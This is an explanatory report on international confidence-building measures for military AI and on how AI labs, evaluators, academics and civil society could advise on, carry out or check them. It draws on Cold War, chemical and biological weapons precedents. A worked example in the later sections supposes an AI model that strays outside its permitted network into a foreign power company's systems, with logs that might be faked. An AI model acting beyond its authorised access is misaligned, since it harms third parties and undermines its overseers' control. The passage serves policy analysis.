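# Involving AI labs, civil society and researchers in the design of international confidence-building measures for AI

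## What confidence-building measures are and who outside government takes part

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps, usually voluntary, that states take to make their conduct more predictable to one another and so lower the risk of unintended conflict. Examples include a direct line between two leaders and advance notice of a military exercise. In *Military CBMs*, the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines them as "planned procedures" that keep hostilities from breaking out or escalating, ease military tension and help countries trust one another.

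Diplomats and researchers now want to extend CBMs to artificial intelligence. An AI system can misidentify an airliner as a bomber or produce a convincing video of a president ordering a surrender, and either could start or worsen a crisis. During the Cold War, governments owned the missiles, ships and armies that their CBMs covered, but private companies develop most of today's foundation models, which are large AI models adaptable to many tasks. Much of the expertise in testing these models is in companies, universities and non-profit institutes. A government that wants CBMs for AI therefore has to decide which outsiders to involve and in what role.

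### Cold War origins

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 convinced the American and Soviet governments that their leaders needed a faster way to reach each other. The United States proposed a direct link that December, and the two governments signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the hotline was a telegraph circuit with a radio backup. Each government maintained its own end and undertook to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward". During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the line to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

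A hotline works only if someone answers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop on AI, recounts that the Chinese military refused a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. One explanation it reports is that Chinese officers saw measures such as hotlines as a disadvantage to their side and as a licence for brazen behaviour.

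The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 regulated conduct, after American and Soviet ships had bumped one another and aircraft had made threatening passes in the late 1960s. The two navies agreed to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, keep surveillance vessels at a safe distance and give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. They also agreed to pass reports of incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review the results. The negotiation took only two sessions of nine days each, which Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes to the naval staffs, who conducted it as a practical discussion away from political attention. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents had become far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. That is an official's impression, and relations between the two countries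 had changed in other ways too. Other countries nevertheless adopted the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, with agreements of this kind.

The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language in 1975, when the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) signed the Helsinki Final Act. The signatories promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. The Soviet Union had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders, and governments could choose whether to invite foreign observers.

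Eleven years later the same states went much further, as the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* records. The notice period rose to 42 days, and the threshold for giving notice fell to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. States had to invite observers from all other participating states to exercises of 17,000 troops or more. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. The host could not refuse, although it could keep inspectors out of restricted sites and did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. The commitments were politically binding but created no legal obligation.

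The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* added a yearly exchange of military information. Each state reported the headquarters location, authorised personnel and numbers of tanks, helicopters and artillery pieces for every brigade or regiment of its land forces. It had 48 hours to answer a question about unusual military activity, and it named a contact point for hazardous incidents. The document also committed governments to promote contacts between "academics and experts in military studies", which gave people outside the chain of command a small role. In fifteen years the CSCE states had moved from optional invitations to inspections on demand. Supporters of CBMs for AI often argue that CBMs can start small in this way.

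### Arms control and domestic regulation

Arms control limits what states may possess or deploy, while CBMs mostly do not. FAS notes that the Incidents at Sea agreement had no direct effect on the size, weaponry or force structure of either navy. Negotiators in Vienna worked on both kinds of agreement at once. According to the OSCE, the CSCE's successor, one set of talks led to the Vienna Document, while NATO and Warsaw Pact members negotiated a separate treaty on conventional forces. That treaty capped the numbers of tanks, artillery pieces and combat aircraft. Under the Vienna Document, states reported such equipment but did not have to give any of it up.

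Some confidence-building measures restrict what states may do. At Stockholm the participants also promised to hold no exercise of more than 75,000 troops unless they had announced it two calendar years earlier. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas classes such promises as "constraint" measures. Multilateral bodies have adopted these less often than transparency or cooperation measures.

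*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022) argues that CBMs cannot replace binding treaties and need not limit a country's development of AI. Because CBMs are voluntary, they can attract governments that would refuse a treaty, but governments can also implement them selectively, deceive each other or change course when domestic politics shift. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, some governments have warned that CBMs must not replace a binding instrument, while others treat them as a worthwhile goal in themselves.

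A domestic law that requires an AI lab to report serious accidents to its own country's regulator may make the public safer, but it gives a rival government no information. The same report becomes part of a confidence-building measure (CBM) when the government shares it with the rival under an understanding between the two. Much of the material for CBMs on AI could come from documents that companies already produce for customers and regulators at home.

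### Four categories of measure for AI

Shoker and colleagues sort the possible measures for AI into four categories, adapted from UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, a UN repository of tested military measures. The categories overlap, since a notice about an accident, for instance, is a form of both communication and transparency.

| Category | Cold War example | Possible counterpart for AI |
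|---|---|---|
| Communication and coordination | The 1963 hotline | A crisis line for events that involve AI; notices of AI accidents |
| Observation and verification | Inspections under the Stockholm Document | Checks that an AI system keeps to an agreed restriction |
| Cooperation and integration | The Conflict Prevention Centre, a forum for CSCE states | Joint crisis exercises; joint searches for a model's failures |
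| Transparency | The yearly exchange of military information | System cards, in which developers publish a model's intended uses, limits and test results |

The UN repository's five categories include military constraints, such as limits on exercises, and training and education. The workshop's scheme omits both and adds transparency. Leaving out constraints makes the scheme easier for governments and companies to accept, since nobody has to refrain from building or using anything, but it also limits what the measures can achieve. The ideas listed in Puscas's 2024 report do include constraints, such as agreements to keep AI out of particular high-risk uses.

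### Dual use

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military or harmful ends. For example, a hospital might use a language model to summarise patient records, a software firm might use the same model to find faults in its code, and a military planning staff might use it to condense intelligence reports and compare supply routes. The model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, can be identical for all three. The customers differ in the instructions they give, the documents and tools they connect, any further training they add and what they do with the answers.

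A declaration that a country holds forty copies of an AI model would reveal very little compared with a declaration that it holds forty missiles. A model is a file that its owner can copy quickly, and a single installation can serve thousands of users. A missile is a physical object with a narrow purpose, and a state needs a factory and time to build another.

Inspection has different problems. An inspector who opened the file would not learn from it who uses the model or for what. The file also would not plainly show what the model can do. Shoker and colleagues point out that developers themselves often discover new capabilities only through testing after training. Test results may also become outdated, because more training or a new set of tools can change the model's behaviour. An inspection thorough enough to follow the model into use could expose information about the hospital's patients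 and the developer's trade secrets, along with the military plans.

Efforts to detect or prevent misuse have concentrated on hardware because chips and data centres are easier to monitor than software. Shoker and colleagues expect hardware controls to be insufficient on their own because algorithms are improving, further training is cheap and models are freely available. Hardware is also dual-use, since the same data centre can serve civilian and military customers. International law on weapons has a gap too. The UN forum on autonomous weapons covers things that states recognise as weapons, so it may not cover a program that summarises intelligence reports, even if a general acts on the summary.

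Cybersecurity is the closest comparison. National cyber capabilities are so hard to observe that multilateral work relies on what states say about themselves, according to Puscas's 2024 report. In AI, a state often cannot say much without first asking a company. A participant in UNIDIR's 2024 consultation with governments similarly argued that dual use calls for several forms of interaction, including with industry.

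### Actors outside government

"Non-state actor" here means a company, university, research institute, professional body or civil society organisation, and excludes armed groups. These actors differ widely in what they know and what they control.

Labs with closed models keep the parameters on servers they control and sell access to the models. They hold the training records and test results, can often see how customers use a model, and can change or withdraw it. They see less of how a model is used when a military customer runs it on its own secure network.

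Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download and run. This lets outsiders check the model directly, but the developer cannot recall it. Shoker and colleagues describe a case in which someone further trained GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, on posts from the forum 4chan. Hugging Face, the platform that hosted the result, first restricted access and then removed it. Hugging Face could act because it was the host, but even a host cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. A confidence-building measure for open models that involved only their original developers would overlook both the role of hosts and the copies already in circulation.

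Academics study how AI systems fail and how governments misread one another, and they can meet foreign colleagues without speaking for their own state. Evaluators are organisations that specialise in testing models, for example to see whether a model helps users build weapons. Some governments run institutes that do the same work. An evaluator can give a second opinion on a developer's claims if the developer grants access. Without access, the claims are hard to confirm, and rival states may each have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

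Humanitarian and disarmament groups, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, know the laws of war and the effects of weapons on civilians, though they usually have no models to open to inspection or logs to share. They can raise harms that militaries and suppliers might overlook when talking to each other. Groups that campaign for binding limits may doubt whether voluntary measures are enough.

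### Five roles

A company or charity can take part in a CBM in different ways. In 2013 a UN expert group on outer space proposed that states ask who should implement each measure and who will be able to confirm that it has been implemented. For AI, it helps to separate five roles: advising on a measure, drafting it, carrying it out, checking it and being its subject. In 1972 the two navies filled almost all of these roles. Their staffs negotiated rules for the navies' own conduct, their captains followed the rules, and their representatives met each year to review that conduct.

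Different groups could fill different roles in a confidence-building measure for AI. For example, two governments might agree to warn each other when a model malfunctions dangerously in military use. University researchers might advise on which malfunctions count, which participants in the 2023 workshop left unresolved, and diplomats would draft the text. The lab whose model was the subject of the measure would notice the fault and tell its government, which would send the warning. An independent evaluator might then try to reproduce the fault.

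Problems arise when one organisation takes on too many of these roles. A lab that helped to draft the agreement could press for a definition of "incident" that spares it embarrassment. If the lab also checked compliance, the rival government would have only the lab's word to rely on. Advising is less risky because governments can ignore advice, though they may struggle to judge it when the adviser knows far more than they do.

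Private actors sometimes develop confidence-building measures (CBMs) without governments. When talks between states on outer space stalled, satellite companies developed their own best practices to protect their investments. Puscas calls these "unofficial CBMs". Such practices can prevent accidents, but they cannot commit a state, because satellite operators cannot make promises on behalf of its air force.

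### Official talks and unofficial dialogue

Diplomats classify international talks by whether the participants are government officials. Track 1 talks are official negotiations between government representatives, and they produced all the Cold War agreements above. Track 2 talks are unofficial dialogues between non-officials from different states, such as academics, retired officers or company researchers. If serving officials join the non-officials, usually in a personal capacity, the talks are called Track 1.5.

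A process is multi-stakeholder if governments and non-state actors both take part, regardless of who makes the final decision. This is a separate classification from diplomatic tracks, which describe dialogue between states. If American officials consult American labs, the process is multi-stakeholder but does not belong to any track, because no other state is involved.

People in Track 2 can propose ideas their governments have not approved, and drop them without diplomatic consequences. Shoker and colleagues suggest using such meetings for table-top exercises, in which participants from competing countries talk through an imagined crisis and may find scenarios neither side had considered. The 2024 list by Puscas includes Track 2 exchanges between scientists on how to report AI incidents and how to red-team a model, or deliberately search it for failures. The participants can agree on a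 method and start using it in their own laboratories, but they cannot oblige a defence ministry to report anything. A proposal meant to bind governments therefore still has to go through Track 1.

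## The theoretical case for and against involving labs and outside experts

### Why states misjudge each other

The theory behind confidence-building measures explains how states that want to avoid a war can still end up in one. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the fact that no higher authority protects states, so each has to look after its own security. The steps it takes tend to make other states less secure. A government that buys missiles for defence alarms its neighbour, which then buys missiles too. Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when being cheated would do them little harm, when both would gain a lot from cooperation, and when each expects the other to cooperate. The security dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. AI often fails that last condition,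 since a model that searches for software faults looks the same whether its owner wants to repair or exploit them.

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational governments fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarises his two main answers: states have private information about their strength and resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, and they cannot always commit to keeping a bargain.

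An example adapted from the essay shows how private information can cause a war. Suppose two states dispute a territory, and the stronger has an 80% chance of winning a war over it. Fighting would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value. The stronger state would accept any share above 70%, and the weaker would concede up to 90%, so both would prefer any division between those figures to war. Now suppose the weaker state wrongly thinks its rival has only a 55% chance of winning. It will then concede no more than 65%, so no division satisfies both sides. The stronger state could announce its true strength, but a bluffing state would make the same announcement, so the weaker state has little reason to believe it. A CBM can help by producing evidence that is harder to fake than an announcement.

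CBMs do much less to solve the commitment problem, which the LessWrong essay describes as the greater danger in a race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A state might know exactly how advanced its rival's models are and still attack, because it expects the rival to break any promise once the rival is stronger. More accurate information from AI labs would not remove that motive and could strengthen it.

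### What the early proposals left to governments

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and several co-authors applied this reasoning to military AI. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued that countries cannot be certain how a new technology changes the implicit rules of warfare until they have fought with it. International dialogue might help them learn sooner. They also concluded that Cold War measures were unlikely to work again unless adapted to present conditions.

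Horowitz and Paul Scharre offered a longer list, as ideas for discussion, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They worried, among other things, that if an autonomous drone fired on a country's forces, that country might be unable to tell whether the other side's leaders intended it. They proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave near foreign forces, and could include a hotline and notice of deployments in disputed areas. Foreign militaries could often check whether a drone followed the rules by watching what it did, even though they cannot read its code. Countries might also mark their autonomous systems, keep them out of certain areas and promise that humans will control every decision to launch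 a nuclear weapon.

The CNAS paper acknowledges that such rules can fail. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to follow the old law on capturing merchant ships, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents between them continued.

Shoker and colleagues report that Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in a 2021 article for *The Washington Quarterly*, distinguished several ways AI could lead to conflict. A system can malfunction, leaders or operators can worsen a crisis by using it inappropriately, and uncertainty about an algorithm's behaviour can stop states from signalling clearly to each other. A CBM for reporting malfunctions addresses only part of the problem. Horowitz and Kahn also argued that year that the new Biden administration could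 foster cooperation on military AI while pursuing US military leadership.

These proposals leave most of the work to governments. The CNAS paper defines CBMs as actions that states take and gives outsiders a few supporting roles. Academics would hold Track 2 dialogues, and civilian scientists would cooperate on AI safety, as American and Soviet scientists did on the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz space mission. Military testing standards could start from the standards that private bodies write for civilian AI. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) still proposes an autonomous incidents agreement between states.

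That division of labour suits a navy's drone, because the navy sets its mission and keeps the records, but it suits a commercial foundation model less well. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes involving academics, civil society and the "frontier labs", the companies that build the most advanced models. Two of the article's four authors worked at OpenAI, which would be an obvious candidate to take part.

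### Technical knowledge

Governments cannot write sensible rules for models they do not understand, and most of the engineers who build these models work in industry and research organisations, as Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025), the private sector has significant advantages over the public sector throughout AI production, and the spread of AI in national militaries has given technology companies "a seat at the high table".

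Governments have had trouble catching up. In 2024, Shoker and colleagues compared the $10 million then under discussion in the US Senate for AI safety work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology with the £100 million that Britain had given its own AI safety institute. Companies were offering machine-learning specialists pay packages in the high six figures. Shoker and colleagues doubt that states will commit to a code of conduct without a scientific baseline. If two governments agreed to report "dangerous malfunctions" but could not distinguish a malfunction from ordinary behaviour, neither could apply the agreement.

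Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends including more scientists and technical experts in unofficial dialogues to identify technical problems and solutions. It also recommends a key role for US national laboratories, including Sandia's own monitoring centre. As a technical laboratory, Sandia has an interest in both recommendations, though they may still be right.

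An AI lab's engineers can explain that a model misreads certain radar images, but only a defence ministry can promise not to rely on it in a crisis. The engineers may also know little about how a crew behaves under pressure. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Shoker and colleagues recount that the ship's Aegis radar system first identified the aircraft as military and later as civilian, but the operators kept to the first reading. The commander of another ship nearby had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian, but kept quiet because he trusted the Aegis system more than his own judgement. Engineers would not have predicted either decision by testing the radar system alone.

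This objection applies to letting labs make promises on a state's behalf, but not to asking for their advice. However, that advice needs a second opinion. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that companies and individuals have strong incentives to oversell advanced AI to attract investment. A rival government that believed such claims might become more frightened and more willing to attack. Academics with no stake in a lab can help officials on both sides discount exaggerated claims.

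### Control of logs, access and release

Governments can hire experts, but a lab with a closed model controls its logs, access to the model and the release of new versions. If someone used the lab's commercial service to attack a foreign network, the lab might be the only organisation able to identify the account that gave the instructions, and it could suspend the account immediately. A government would have to ask or compel the lab to do either.

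A lab's help with designing these measures matters even though governments can usually pass laws that require it to hand over records without its consent. An agreement might require records that the lab never kept or deletes after a month, or a report within an hour when its engineers need a day to reconstruct what the model did. Diplomats are unlikely to spot such problems on their own.

One objection to involving labs is that they may not see how armed forces use their models. The Belfer Center notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI once banned military use of their models but later dropped the bans, which allows smaller states to license the models for military purposes. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that its Claude model was running in a Top Secret environment, where it helped the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons evaluate risks. A company cannot simply pass records from such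 an environment to a foreign government, even if its own staff can read them.

In another essay from the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect commercial progress in AI to remain fairly visible, but warn that states could use it to hide military applications. A lab could honestly report that its logs contained nothing suspicious while a copy of its model was running an attack from a military network. A rival that relied on the report would be worse informed than if it had received no report.

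Labs are most useful as sources of information about incidents on their own commercial services. They are less useful for incidents on classified networks, and they can say almost nothing about downloaded copies of open-weight models. A lab's statement to a foreign government would have to specify the service and period it covered, so that nobody took it to apply to every copy of the model.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest, however, that military AI on isolated networks with distinct hardware could leave signs that foreign monitors can detect. They compare this to rocketry. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack while leaving space launchers above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart. Governments could make military AI similarly distinguishable,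 though the decision would be theirs rather than the labs'.

### Outside checks and leaks

A rival may find a lab's statement that its model malfunctioned as hard to believe as a government's, especially if the lab sells to that government's army. An outside examiner can make the claim more credible if the rival believes the examiner would report a lie.

The 2024 article by Shoker and colleagues recommends red teaming and evaluations. Evaluations measure a model's abilities and safety with standard tasks, such as multiple-choice questions or simulations. Both methods examine how a model responds to prompts, so they are less likely to reveal how its developer built it. In 2023 several labs and the White House held a public exercise at DefCon, a hacker convention, where visitors red-teamed the labs' models. Rival governments could hold similar exercises in private and, if trust grew, exchange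 the prompts their testers used.

The article acknowledges that these methods give only a partial view. Testers cannot try enough prompts to find everything a very large model can do. The version they test may also differ from the one they need to assess. The 2023 workshop proceedings by Shoker and colleagues note that system cards often describe a model before its final safety training, while outsiders can usually use only the version after it. An examiner's findings are even less reliable if the developer has withheld evidence.

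Vaynman and Volpe object more fundamentally that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that a thorough inspection would expose secrets about both. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, visit dedicated facilities and learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft from touring a power plant.

The strength of this objection depends on what the examiner has to establish. An examiner may only need to run a model in a controlled setting to find out whether it tends to go outside its permitted network. Showing that a state has no hidden military version is much harder, because no test of one model can rule out the existence of another. The dead zone is therefore a bigger obstacle to limits on AI than to incident notices. Even simple tests can reveal sensitive information, since an enemy could use a list of the tasks a military model fails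 to decide where to attack. An examiner could reduce this risk by giving the rival a short finding and keeping the underlying results confidential.

### Legitimacy, compliance and self-interest

Countries without large military research programmes will also be affected by military AI. Shoker and colleagues (2024) argue that shared test results could put these countries on a more equal footing, and they call non-governmental partners from around the world essential to the design of confidence-building measures. They contend that states join such measures only if they see the risks in a similar way, and that shared evidence can help them do so. Their claim that inclusion is essential rests on argument, because they do not compare processes that included outsiders with processes that excluded them.

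Vaynman and Volpe attribute companies' compliance to profit. Wood with Forest Stewardship Council certification sells at higher prices, and large retailers insist on it, so producers have a reason to accept the scheme's rules. In the Kimberley Process, which regulates trade in rough diamonds, customs agencies provide enforcement that companies could not manage alone. Firms also join because they fear exclusion from a market. Governments are major buyers of AI and could make participation in a confidence-building measure a condition of military contracts.

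A company that joins for profit will prefer rules that increase its profit. A large lab might support a reporting standard that requires an expensive testing department, because it already has one and a smaller competitor does not. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some governance arrangements could entrench leading companies and make it harder for others to enter the market. Civil society groups and academics can object to such rules during drafting, provided they understand the technical details and have a real say. A single seat for all "non-state actors" would not give them that say, since consultations have found measurable differences between businesses and other non-state actors.

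Theorists also disagree about how many participants a regime should have. Vaynman and Volpe favour an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies because they argue that cartels work best with few members who have similar interests. Members would agree on ways to mark military AI systems as military, and impose stricter conditions on non-members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that export nuclear technology, similarly kept India from buying sensitive technology until it granted the country an exemption in 2008. In their 2023 proceedings, Shoker and colleagues also count the need for fewer negotiating parties as an advantage of CBMs. A small group may agree on rules faster and enforce them more easily, but countries that did not help write them may see them as a way to hold back competitors. Governments could consult widely on what to report but limit the exchange of reports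 to the few states and labs directly involved, although the excluded countries might still object.

### Can states share safety knowledge without sharing performance?

If knowledge that makes AI safer were separate from knowledge that makes it more powerful, rivals could share the safety knowledge and keep the rest secret. Shoker and colleagues argue that the two can largely be separated. For example, they call a model's ability to explain nuclear physics a capability, and its refusal to give details of bomb-building a safety measure. They observe that performance can improve with little change in safety, and conclude that states can coordinate on security while restricting research that improves performance. They add that this separation helps explain why commercial labs often publish safety research.

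The observation does not fully support the conclusion, because making a model safer may also make it more useful, even though a more powerful model may be no safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, has made models less likely to produce harmful material and better at following instructions. Similarly, an evaluation that reveals a dangerous ability also shows developers how far they have progressed towards it.

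The CNAS paper identifies the same difficulty in military testing. Teaching another country to test its systems properly could help it field weapons that work better. A government would have to judge whether it had more to fear from a rival's AI being reliable or accident-prone. The paper suggests sharing general information about testing procedures but withholding technical details that would help an adversary. The United States already takes this approach to legal reviews of weapons. It encourages other countries to conduct them but does not share its reviews of particular weapons.

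Whether safety knowledge can be separated from knowledge that improves performance depends on what "safety" means in each case. Training a public chatbot to refuse to help with a biological weapon gives a foreign army little military advantage. A method that stops a target-recognition system from failing in fog would reduce accidents but also make the weapon more effective. A notice that a certain model failed in fog, without the fix, reveals less but still points to a weakness. Labs can help governments sort such cases one by one, though a lab with a competitor in the rival country may classify too much as performance.

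### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an AI model from a lab in country A breaks into the network of a power company in country B. Officials in B think it 50% likely that A's government ordered the intrusion. Otherwise, it was an accident, in which the model was testing the security of one network and strayed into another. The lab then provides logs that appear to show an accident.

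Suppose that such logs would appear in 90% of accidents and 10% of deliberate attacks. Out of 200 intrusions, half of them deliberate, B would expect accident-type logs in 90 accidents and 10 attacks. Only 10 of those 100 cases are attacks, so the logs lower B's estimate from 50% to 10%. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

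P(deliberate, given logs) = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

B may suspect that A would fake the logs. If B thinks 70% of deliberate attacks would come with logs that suggest an accident, its estimate that the intrusion was deliberate falls only to 44%. If an examiner B trusts inspects the original records, and B believes only 20% of deliberate attacks would get past this check, the estimate falls to 18%. The table also covers a case where relations are worse and B begins 80% sure that the intrusion was deliberate.

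| B's view of the logs | Share of deliberate attacks with accident-type logs | Estimate after logs, starting from 50% | Estimate after logs, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faking is rare | 10% | 10% | 31% |
| Faking is common | 70% | 44% | 76% |
| A trusted examiner has checked them | 20% | 18% | 47% |

The logs are the same in every row, and only B's belief about faking changes. An examiner trusted by A but not by B would leave the estimate at 44%, however competent. B therefore needs a say in choosing the examiner. If B starts out very suspicious, even a check it trusts leaves it close to evenly divided (last column). The CNAS paper makes a similar point about dialogue between militaries, which is hardest when the two sides trust each other least.

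With the examiner in place, a lack of accident-type logs would also raise B's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 89%. A lab that withheld records to protect its customers' privacy could make a real accident look like an attack. An agreement could reduce this danger by stating in advance which records a lab may withhold and who may inspect them in confidence.

Shoker and colleagues argue in a 2024 article that a claim of malfunction may also be more credible if the developer had already disclosed the weakness behind it. In the example, if the lab had warned months earlier that its model sometimes strayed outside its permitted network, B could rule out that A invented the weakness after the intrusion. But an attacker could also use a published weakness as an excuse, and if B thought A was doing this, the earlier warning could make the logs less convincing.

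### What theory cannot show

The example assumes that officials revise their estimates as Bayes' theorem prescribes, but people in a crisis may not. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that time pressure makes decision-makers more likely to rely on quick, intuitive judgement, and that overconfidence in a machine makes people less likely to look for its errors. An official with an hour to respond might ignore an examiner's report or trust it too much.

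Better information may also lower the risk of war without making any particular war predictable. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If a crisis over an AI incident ended peacefully, it would be hard to prove that a lab's logs were the reason.

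Theory also cannot establish whether a lab would hand over embarrassing logs, whether its government would pass them on unaltered, or whether a rival would accept any foreign examiner. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that researchers still lacked the evidence to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability, because AI's integration into nuclear systems was at too early a stage.

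## Precedents from chemical, biological and cyber security

Chemical manufacturers have let foreign examiners see sensitive records since the 1990s, which shows that some companies will accept such access. In chemical, biological and cyber security, governments negotiated over dual-use technologies that people outside government owned or understood best. Governments involved these outsiders at different stages and with different results. A fourth case, the European Union's AI Act, is a civilian law, but some researchers propose drawing on it for ideas about CBMs on military AI.

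### The chemical industry and the 1993 convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many ingredients of these weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and a precursor of mustard gas. Inspectors therefore had to enter commercial plants to enforce the ban. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, observed that earlier arms control treaties had little direct impact on private industry. Inspections of missile factories were a rare exception.

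Negotiations in Geneva stalled in the 1980s. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* describes two of the technical problems negotiators faced: how to separate weapons-relevant chemicals from those in legitimate use, and how to design effective checks. Companies also feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets.

Governments tested chemical weapons inspections before they had a treaty requiring them. The archive of CBW Events, a non-governmental project that follows talks on chemical and biological weapons, lists an Australian paper of June 1986 on a trial inspection in the chemical industry. From 1988 other negotiating states ran trials too, many at working commercial plants. Inspectors tried to confirm that a plant was not making weapons ingredients, while its managers watched for questions that would expose a formula or a customer. Negotiators could then drop or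 rewrite rules that failed, and plant owners could judge from experience how intrusive inspections were.

In September 1989 the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, chaired a conference in Canberra that brought manufacturers together with 70 governments for the first time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, the industry delegates represented 95% of the world's chemical producers. They had previously disagreed about inspections, but promised to help achieve a global ban on chemical weapons and called for all stocks and weapons factories to be destroyed. American, European, Japanese and Australian industries had prepared the statement over several months. Developing countries were the last to agree, because they feared that a ban would hold back their economies. Libya and Syria boycotted the conference, but both depended largely on foreign companies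 for ingredients, so a commitment by suppliers could affect them anyway.

In March 1992 Evans presented a complete draft treaty, and the negotiators finished that year. According to a 2012 article from IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, the support of industry and civil society was critical to many countries' ratification. That is plausible, but nobody can say how long the treaty would have taken without the manufacturers, because much else changed in those years. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide Bernauer wrote during the talks, describes rapid progress in 1989 and mentions a conference in Paris that January as well as the one in Canberra. The Cold War was ending, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their own chemical weapons.

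Chemical manufacturers also had their own reasons to want a treaty. Private sales had helped chemical weapons spread during the 1980s, which embarrassed the industry. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so a company could lose customers if its own government did not join. AI labs would have a comparable motive only if governments imposed a similar commercial penalty for staying out of an agreement.

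### Protecting trade secrets during inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules addressed manufacturers' main fear, that inspections would expose confidential information. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and their employer, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), must classify the information they collect. A special commission considers disputes about leaks.

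The most detailed protections apply to challenge inspections, which a state can request if it suspects another of cheating. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. Inspectors can then find out whether a vat holds a nerve-agent ingredient without learning the recipe of the product inside.

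*Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia*, by the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), reports that all inspections there went smoothly and that officials protected companies' confidential information. A host government has little reason to publicize problems, but the OPCW has since carried out thousands of industry inspections worldwide, and the industry has not turned against the treaty. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so during that time the confidentiality protections were not tested in the situation they were meant for.

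The chemical rules show that governments and companies can accept the kind of short, restricted finding that an examiner of AI models might give. However, chemists agree on how to identify a listed chemical, and a second laboratory can repeat the analysis, whereas AI evaluators have no equally settled test for dangerous behaviour.

### Annual returns on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year in order to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about one another's work. Diplomats set that aim, and in 1987 a meeting of scientific and technical experts worked out what states would report and how. The scientists took part in the drafting on behalf of their governments, so they were not independent of the states that would report.

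States expanded the returns in 1991 to roughly their present scope. The returns now cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Many of the laboratories and factories belong to universities or companies, so a government has to collect much of the information for its return from them.

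Participation has grown slowly. Daniel Feakes, who heads the treaty's small secretariat, gave delegates the figures in an August 2025 briefing transcribed by the United Nations (2025). A record 113 states submitted a return in 2024, about 60% of the 189 members counted in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). Another 102 returns had arrived by mid-August 2025. The number of members that had never submitted a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. The secretariat ran 55 training events over part of that period, which may have helped.

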